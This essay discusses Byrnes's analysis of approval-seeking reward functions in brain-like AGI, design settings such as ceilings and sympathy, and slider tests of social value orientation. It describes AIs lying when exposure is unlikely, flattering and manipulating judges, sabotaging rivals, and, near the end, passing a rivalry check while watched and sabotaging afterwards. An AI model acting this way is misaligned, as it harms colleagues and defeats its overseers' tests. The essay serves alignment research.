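Byrnes imagines an optimist who argues that an AI that flatters people can still be useful, because people can safely use it for work they are able to check. For example, they can test whether a program sorts a list correctly, however the AI describes it. His imagined pessimist replies that people can't check the most important jobs in this way, such as protecting the world from a dangerous AI.

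### Whether good behaviour depends on being caught

Among people of roughly equal power, the desire for approval does a lot of good. People keep promises and return wallets partly because others would think badly of them if they didn't. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes argues both sides of whether this would still hold for an AI far more powerful than anyone who might judge it.

Byrnes's pessimist argues from Byrnes's own unusually scrupulous honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this only because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies so safe that the idea of being caught would seem incoherent to it, and then nothing would stop it from lying.

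Suppose, for example, that a lie gains 2 units of approval if it succeeds and loses 98 if somebody exposes it. With a 5% chance of exposure, the liar can expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 98 = −3, so honesty is the better policy. With a chance of one in a thousand, the same lie is worth about 1.9. The difference comes from the AI's greater skill at avoiding exposure, since its reward function and people's disapproval of lying haven't changed. Making the AI more afraid of exposure wouldn't help much, because a ruthless but cautious AI would wait until it had a better plan.

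The optimist replies that people want more than the rewards of a good reputation. Some care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, even though the cartoon character can't catch them lying and nobody tries to brainwash it into liking them. An agent that wants to be the kind of agent its heroes would admire can't get what it wants by deceiving them, let alone altering them.

The optimist also asks Byrnes to look at his feelings more carefully. Byrnes worries about somebody catching him in a lie even when that person would hardly mind. But disagreeing with people in public barely troubles him when he is confident that he is right, although he knows some of them will think less of him. If he only feared disapproval, the disagreement should trouble him more than the lie. He seems to be protecting his picture of himself as honest and correct.

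*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a mechanism that could make this possible. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function in effect responds to the brain's own thoughts, so imagined disapproval feels bad even if nobody will know about the lie. An AI with this kind of reward function might be able to hide a lie from every human but still be penalized for it.

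He contrasts this with a programmer who secretly presses a button to reward a robot whenever she notices it following the rules. This reward is also absolute, but he expects the robot to learn only a "desire to be noticed following the rules" and to have a deceptive and ruthless streak. The optimist's argument therefore applies to an absolute approval reward only if the reward responds to what the AI is thinking and the AI comes to imagine the right audience.

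The pessimist replies that pride may work only for a while, because imagined approval has to stay connected to real approval. People who live in complete isolation or have unchecked power over others can become unhinged. The optimist points to Lee Kuan Yew, who had a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. And if humans do need occasional judgment from real people, programmers might find the brain setting responsible and change it in the AI.

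The pessimist doubts that there is such a setting, because the AI could go wrong whether or not it keeps learning from people. Suppose an AI has come to feel good about honesty because people praised its honest answers. If it keeps learning from their praise, it will eventually give a false answer that they praise just as warmly, and it will learn from that too. If the programmers stop this learning, the good feeling stays attached to the AI's old idea of honesty, which may no longer fit once the AI understands the world differently. Byrnes dislikes both outcomes but leans towards letting the learning continue, as it does in people.

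His view falls between the two sides. He thinks some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but they don't arise automatically. He is most hopeful about pride that grows out of a desire that wasn't originally social, such as the desire not to be confused.

The optimist's evidence shows that people have motives besides the fear of exposure, but it comes from introspection and familiar examples, and it doesn't show how strong those motives are on their own. Lee Kuan Yew is a single case, and he still had to consider voters and neighbouring countries. No human has ever had the kind of power over everyone else that Byrnes imagines, so human history can't settle the question. The pessimist's argument shows that fear of exposure would stop working, but not that this fear was the main thing keeping people honest.

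### Changing what people admire

A powerful AI might also want both to follow its society's norms and to have something they forbid. Byrnes's pessimist fears that it would gradually shift the norms, perhaps without intending to, until it could have what it wanted without breaking them. An AI that wanted admiration could similarly shift people's tastes, slowly teaching them to admire whatever it was good at, without brainwashing anyone.

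The optimist replies that an AI proud of its conduct would notice this pattern and disapprove of it. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge, but a single AI with great foresight could see where it was going. The pessimist then objects that this is inconsistent, because the AI is supposed to care about its conduct more than about results and also to keep watch over distant results. The optimist says the two can be parts of one story the AI tells about itself, in which it acts well now and helps bring about a good future.

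Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could easily occur in practice. *6 reasons* says that an agent with ordinary goals will try to preserve them, since it can't cure cancer tomorrow if it has stopped wanting to. Approval Reward creates no such pressure, because people are generally happy for their desires to change if their friends and idols would be impressed by the new ones. This should make an AI easier to correct while its idols have good judgement. But it's also a reason to worry, because what the AI takes pride in could drift along with their judgement, including when the AI caused their judgement to change.

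### Whether humans count as judges

All of this assumes that the AI cares what humans think of it. One reader of Byrnes's work doubted that it would. Birds have preferences about food, territory and mates, but people choose their lunch without caring whether birds approve. An AGI might be just as indifferent to human approval, or it might treat humans as an out-group and care only about the approval of other AIs.

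Byrnes answered that nobody can discuss this properly without a much more detailed plan for building the AGI. Its programmers could adjust various settings, some unlike anything in a human or animal brain. He agreed that somebody needs to list these settings and work out how each might fail as the world changes, or as the AI modifies itself or builds successors. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves the objection unanswered until such a plan exists.

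As a partial answer, his *Notes* suggest that programmers could decide whose approval the AI cares about by giving it a program that recognises particular people on video. He thinks this puts programmers in a better position than parents, whose teenagers may come to admire terrible people.

But another part of his theory supports the objection. Approval is worth less when less is at stake, so an AGI that no human could help or harm would care little about human approval, just as his nine-year-old hardly cared about a four-year-old's admiration. If the stakes it sensed with the manager fell from 3 to 0.1, the manager's praise would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 units instead of 6. The AI would then have little reason either to brainwash him or to treat him well. To prevent this, programmers would have to keep the stakes artificially high, which would also preserve the motive to manipulate him.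 Another reader made the related point that even a reliable desire for human approval might be a bad goal for a superintelligence, much like a desire to see people smile.

An AI might also stop caring about some people while still caring about others. Byrnes notes that people constantly decide, without quite realising it, whether to empathise with somebody or shut them out, and that the decision depends partly on which feels better. An AI that found criticism unpleasant might come to ignore its critics. Conversely, an AI that responded to anything with a face might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

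Approval Reward protects people who never judge the AI only indirectly, by giving the AI a reason to treat them well if its judges would want that. Sympathy Reward protects them directly if the AI regards them as friends. But Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward would ruthlessly try to make people feel good, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. This is one reason he wants the AI to have Approval Reward too. People usually change how they help someone if that person dislikes the help, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

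An AGI may turn out to have neither reward. Language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn by imitating people who have it. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to lack it unless programmers deliberately build it in, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Without it, the AGI would presumably treat the people who judge it like everyone else, as things to use or avoid.

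The table below assumes that the programmers have succeeded in giving the AI one reward or the other, with no Sympathy Reward.

| Kind of reward | Human | Likely treatment | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Rival | Sabotage, if it costs the AI less than it gains from the rival's loss | The formula; Kanchi's experiment with language models; by analogy, Zizzo and Oswald |
| Relative | Judge | Flattery, and slander of rivals | Measured flattery in language models; the formula alone for slander |
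| Relative | Bystander | Neglect, or hostility if the AI compares itself with everyone | The formula alone |
| Absolute | Rival | Indifference, or sabotage if approval is scarce | The formula |
| Absolute | Judge | Flattery, then manipulation if the AI is powerful enough, unless pride restrains it | Measured flattery in language models; Byrnes's argument for manipulation; introspection and human examples for pride |
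| Absolute | Bystander | Neglect, unless the AI's judges care about the bystander | The formula; by analogy, how people treat birds |

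## Design choices and how to test them

Programmers who wanted an AI with an absolute approval reward to treat people well could leave out comparison and also adjust several other settings in Byrnes's circuit. He discusses many of these in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Nobody can test them on a brain-like AGI yet, so the case for each one rests on argument, with some arithmetic from the simplified formulas.

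### Leaving out spite and the wish to be feared

The easiest change is to keep the friend–enemy parameter, *f*, always positive. This would rule out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, which both require a negative *f*. Suppose envy makes the AI see its human colleague as less of a friend, and *f* falls from 0.5 to a minimum of 0.1. Her happiness (*v* = 4, *s* = 1) would then add 0.4 units to the AI's reward instead of 2, but it could never reduce it.

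The AI would no longer enjoy her failures, but it could still have reasons to cause them. If they were competing for the same promotion, it might sabotage her even with *f* fixed at 0.5. A tiny positive *f* is hardly different from indifference, so the minimum would have to be large enough to matter. One reader of the *Notes* worried about an AI whose concern for people faded steeply with geographical or ideological distance, so that it cared about one nation's security and little else.

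Removing spite could also make the AI worse at reading people, which is why Byrnes considers keeping a little of it, perhaps only during training. With his circuit, the AI recognises other people's feelings through its own, so an AI that had never felt spite might overlook it in a customer or mistake it for something else.

The alternative bypasses the AI's own feelings. The AI would watch a lot of video of people and form concepts of their emotions, and programmers would then find and label these concepts inside the AI. Byrnes leans towards this method, although it would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has.

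The reader also suspected that the same mechanism produces both friends and enemies, and that separating the two would get harder as the AI became more capable. Byrnes guesses that they depend on different groups of cells, which would suggest they can be separated, but there is no direct evidence for either view.

The drive to feel feared should be easier to leave out, because Byrnes attributes it to a separate circuit and sees no use for it in an AGI. An AI without this drive wouldn't enjoy frightening people, but it might still frighten them to get something else. In the 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it positive feedback. This could work if the programmers base the reward on ratings, since a terrified person's five-star rating would count as much as anyone else's. But if the reward responds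 to people's feelings, as Byrnes's circuit does, the person's terror would lower the AI's reward.

### Choosing the judges

Programmers could limit Approval Reward to particular people, whom the AI would recognise on video. Recordings of people could give the AI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since nobody in them is thinking about the AI. To earn Approval Reward, the AI would have to talk with the chosen people, solve problems for them and hear them say "great!". Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people and not animals. He expects animals to benefit anyway, because most people want them treated well when that requires no sacrifice.

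Limiting whose approval rewards the AI would stop it from picking terrible role models or trading approval with other AIs. But it could also make approval scarcer. If the only judge has one hour a day, the AI and its colleagues have to compete for that hour. They would have less reason to compete if several judges had time for everyone and graded against a fixed standard.

An AI might also fool the recognition program with a fake video of a delighted judge. If it could modify itself or build successors, it might undo the programmers' choice. Byrnes expects his plans to survive self-modification if they work at all, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

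### A ceiling on admiration

When the AI rebuilt the manager's brain in the earlier example, its reward rose from 6 units to 6,000. Programmers could weaken this temptation by making the reward level off. One simple curve is

*R* = 12*a* / (*a* + 6)

where *a* is the approval the AI receives and *R* is its reward. However large *a* becomes, *R* never reaches 12.

| Approval (*a*) | Reward without a ceiling | Reward with this curve |
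|---|---|---|
| 6 (ordinary praise) | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 60 | 60 | 10.9 |
| 6,000 (rebuilt brain) | 6,000 | 11.99 |

With this curve, rebuilding the manager's brain gains the AI just under 6 units instead of 5,994. The curve also makes a risky attempt less attractive. If the AI would lose all its approval by failing, the attempt is worthwhile without a ceiling when its chance of success is above 0.1%, but with the ceiling that chance has to be above 50%.

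In the comments on the *Notes*, a reader made a broader case for AIs that dislike risk, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Such an AI would rather accept a small, safe payment for cooperating than make a risky attempt to take over. Byrnes replied that if people decide whether to follow the AI's advice, the safest way to get paid may be to give advice that merely sounds good. He added that if the AI can act without anyone's permission, taking over may not be risky at all. A ceiling is limited for the same reason, since an AI with a 99% chance of success would still do better by rebuilding the manager's brain.

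What the ceiling covers also matters. If each person's approval has its own ceiling, the AI can look for more admirers. If one ceiling covers all the approval it receives in a day, the AI might still take control of the manager to make sure the approval never stops.

A ceiling also makes it harder for the AI to learn the difference between good and excellent work. Raising its approval from 60 to 120 units would add only about half a unit of reward, so an AI that people already admired would have little reason to improve. The AI also might not learn that there is a ceiling if it received only 0 to 12 units of approval in training. Its reward would have risen with every increase, so it might conclude that more approval is always much better.

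### Adding sympathy

A ceiling can make the AI less greedy for credit, but it doesn't make the AI care about its colleague. Sympathy Reward does, and it works like a negative comparison weight if her approval is a fair measure of how good she feels.

Sympathy and a ceiling work well together because the ceiling reduces the gain that sympathy has to outweigh. Suppose again that the AI can pass off its colleague's best idea as its own, which raises its approval from 6 to 7 and lowers hers from 9 to 2. Without a ceiling, the AI gains 1 unit and she loses 7, so sympathy will stop the AI only if λ is below about −0.14. With the ceiling curve above, the AI gains only 0.46 units, and a λ of −0.07 is enough.

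Too much sympathy is dangerous. Besides his example of forcing heroin on everyone, Byrnes suggests that an AI with only Sympathy Reward might kill people and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. His optimist argues that Sympathy Reward overrides every other motive if it is extremely strong and does nothing if it is extremely weak, so some strength in between should do some good without overriding the other motives. His pessimist accepts this with reservations, but points out that nobody knows the right setting. The useful range could also be very narrow, or shift as the AI becomes more powerful.

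Programmers would probably have to find the setting by experiment. In the comments on *Reward function design: a starter pack*, Byrnes notes that people's innate drives vary in strength and that nearly all of them cause serious psychological trouble at either extreme. He says he wouldn't know how to calculate the happy medium without data. But adjusting the settings helps only if at least one combination is safe. He compares a reward function with a hundred adjustable settings, all of them dangerous, to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

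### Two routes to pride

These settings affect how much the AI wants approval, but not what it becomes proud of. Byrnes describes two routes to pride, which he sees as the ends of a spectrum. On the "person-first" route, Bob becomes a wine connoisseur because his friends admire wine. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving to drink wine. He gets excited when someone else is enthusiastic about wine, and comes to admire that person. He then imagines how good he would look to such a person, and becomes proud of his own knowledge.

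People also seem to project their own excitement onto others, as when a child who loves trains assumes everybody wants to hear about them. Byrnes used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, which a smart AGI would soon correct. He now suspects some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could persist in a very intelligent AI. He isn't sure, and thinks the question is important to settle.

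Byrnes expects the person-first route to produce ordinary status-seeking. Suppose the programmers make the AI want the approval of a judge called Hugh, who values honesty. Hugh will approve of many honest answers, but also of some that only seem honest. These answers have only Hugh's expression of approval in common, so the AI will probably learn to want that, and will lie or cheat to get it. Programmers could try to freeze the AI's desires after it has learned honesty and before it discovers deception, but Byrnes doubts that it would learn honesty first.

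Byrnes is more hopeful about the desire-first route, which starts from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These wouldn't make an AI safe by themselves, since any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. But an AI that loved understanding might come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and take pride in being one. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way. Compassion might develop similarly, because everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around, and many people then become proud of being compassionate.

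Byrnes's favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them, and it would work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others seem worse. People might ignore the AI's advice. The AI might also escape and act on its own if it cared too much about the future, or fail to focus on what matters if it cared too little. He admits he may like the idea partly because the AI would resemble him.

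Pride in understanding should cause less rivalry than pride in winning, because the AI and its colleague can both understand the same proof. But they might still compete to find it first. The desire-first route may also leave the AI needing approval. One reader suggested that people who don't mind disagreement may expect others to agree with them eventually. An AI like that would still have a reason to change people's minds.

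Byrnes would still keep some desire for real people's approval in the design. The AI is supposed to share its insights with them, and he thinks this desire encourages both flattery and respect for democratic fairness.

### Freezing what the AI wants

Programmers also have to decide how long the AGI's desires should keep changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* distinguishes learning that changes beliefs, such as being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, from learning that changes desires, such as enjoying a new activity and wanting to do it again. An AGI has to keep learning facts, but programmers could stop its desires from changing.

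Neither option reliably prevents learned rivalry. Take the AI that came to want victory because winning earned it more praise. If the programmers freeze its desires now, it will still want to win after the manager stops rewarding victories. If they don't, any sabotage the manager fails to notice can sustain the desire. They could freeze its desires before it has competed with anyone, but its reactions might become outdated, like the old idea of honesty that worries Byrnes's pessimist.

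Byrnes thinks the human brain has a partial solution. He imagines that Omega, a supernatural being, offers him worse and worse bargains at the expense of distant aliens, ending with a bubble tea for his spouse in return for the destruction of a planet with billions of inhabitants. Nobody would ever know, but Byrnes would refuse because the thought of the aliens suffering feels bad. He suggests that this reaction lasts because the brain adjusts its model of other people only when people are physically present, so harming somebody far away doesn't teach it that such harm is fine.

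Programmers could let the AI's feelings about winning change only after somebody has checked how it won. Sabotage that nobody noticed before the check would then leave those feelings unchanged, unless it also fooled the checker. An AI that loved winning might also avoid these checks because they could make it love winning less, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

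### Measuring the comparison weight

Comparison could return after programmers have left it out, so they would need a way to measure it. λ is how much the AI will give up to lower someone else's approval by one unit, so they can estimate it by offering the AI choices that affect outcomes for both itself and another.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a short test of this kind for people, the slider measure. It has six items, and each item is a line between two ways of dividing money with somebody else. One line, for example, runs from 85 for yourself and 15 for the other person to 100 for yourself and 50 for them. You choose the point you like best on each line. Your score is an angle:

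angle = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for yourself − 50)]

An AI that always picks the point that puts it furthest ahead receives 90 on average and the other receives 38.3, so its angle is arctan(−11.7 / 40) = −16.3°. Murphy and colleagues call people competitive below about −12°, individualistic from there to 22°, prosocial up to 57° and altruistic above that.

The angle doesn't convert directly into λ, but we can work out which point on each line an agent with the reward *a* − λ*b* would choose.

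| Comparison weight (λ) | Angle on the slider |
|---|---|
| Above 0.43 | −16.3° |
| 0 to 0.43 | −7.8° |
| −0.41 to 0 | 7.8° |
| −0.43 to −0.41 | 28.6° |
| −1 to −0.43 | 37.1° |
| −2.33 to −1 | 52.9° |
| Below −2.33 | 61.4° |

This is too coarse for detecting rivalry. An AI with λ = 0.5 and one with λ = 0.9 would get the same score, although in the earlier example only the second would have discredited the expert when it could still improve its own work. An AI with λ = 0.2 would count as merely individualistic.

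Programmers could estimate λ more precisely by varying how much approval the AI must give up to harm its colleague. Suppose the AI can lower its colleague's approval by 40 units by giving up 10, 20 or 30 units of its own. If it accepts a loss of 10 or 20 but not 30, its λ is between ½ and ¾.

Tests should also vary who is ahead. An AI with λ = ½ would give up 5 units to reduce its colleague's total by 40, whether it had 50 and she had 100 or it had 100 and she had 60. An AI whose envy stops at equality would do this only when it was behind. The units should measure approval rather than money, because an AI might compare itself with others on one but not the other.

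People's slider scores are fairly stable. When 46 people took the test twice, a week apart, 41 landed in the same category both times. But the scores predict behaviour only weakly. Murphy and colleagues also had 100 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. The correlation between people's scores and cooperation was 0.24.

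### Slider scores of language models

Researchers have already given tests like this to language models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that the models mostly score as prosocial, but questions whether they have the stable values these tests assume.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the slider to eight models. Each model's average score was between 8° and 37°, so none was competitive on average. But the scores depended on how the researchers asked. Listing the same options in reverse order tended to lower them, and GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself but prosocial when it predicted what a human participant would choose.

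A model's own slider score also had no detectable effect on its choices in a game in which two players take turns with a growing pot. A player can either take 75% of the pot, which leaves the other player 25% and ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow.

When Saponara and colleagues instead told the models to act on slider answers from real people, more prosocial answers generally made them less likely to take the pot. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reports a similar result in a game about sharing resources, where models with selfish angles more often asked for more than they offered. Models can evidently act out a social orientation on request, which makes the slider less trustworthy as a safety test, because a capable AI could also act prosocial whenever it expected somebody to score it.

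### A check to repeat during training

Programmers could repeat a test throughout training, because a single test before release wouldn't show whether comparison had developed through learning, or when. The check described here is only a proposal, and nobody has shown that it works. Researchers could try it first on simple agents like the ones that picked apples.

At regular intervals, the programmers would copy the AI, switch off learning in the copy and give it choices like the ones above as part of its ordinary work. The approval the AI itself receives would be the same in every version of a choice, and only the information about its colleague would change.

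| Version | What the AI sees | Sign of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Only its own approval | None (this is the baseline) |
| Visible | Its colleague's approval too, which it can't affect | It values its own approval less when hers is higher |
| Visible and changeable | The same, plus a way to lower her approval at a cost | It pays to lower her approval |
| No colleague | The same number, as a reading from a machine | A reaction here points to craving, not rivalry with a person |

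The colleague's approval should be random, and the AI should know that this approval has no effect on later rewards. Otherwise, even an agent that cares only about absolute reward might react to the approval, either as a clue about what the agent itself could get or because approval is scarce.

A brain-like AGI would also keep an internal estimate of how good each outcome is, which programmers might be able to read. Suppose it values its own 6 units of approval at 6 when its colleague gets nothing, but at 4.2 when she gets 9. Its λ is (6 − 4.2) / 9 = 0.2. If λ was near zero early in training and later rose to 0.2, comparison has probably returned through learning, even if the AI hasn't yet accepted less approval in order to harm anyone.

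Some variation in scores is normal. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) reports on 495 Dutch people who took the slider test once a month for six months. Their scores were stable overall, but among those who completed every round, about 7% of month-to-month changes were larger than 13.6°. Programmers could give the test to copies of an AI hundreds of times, with different wordings and orders of options, to measure how much scores ordinarily vary before treating a change as a warning.

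The check could miss rivalry in an AI that knew it was being tested. Such an AI could refuse to harm its colleague during the check and sabotage her afterwards. It might recognize the test when its colleague's approval suddenly became visible. Repeating the check would also give it more chances to learn what a test looks like, unless the copies' experiences never reached the original. Reading the AI's internal estimates would make rivalry harder to hide, but not impossible. A failed check is therefore stronger evidence of rivalry than a passed check is of its absence. If the programmers kept changing the AI until it passed, they might also end up with an AI that could pass the check but was still rivalrous.

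Even an honest result might not carry over to the real world, where the AI could have far more power than in any test. Byrnes calls the design of such tests "a terrifyingly hard problem" and gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but is indifferent to humans. If its colleagues in the test were all AIs, it could pass every time and still be willing to sabotage a human.
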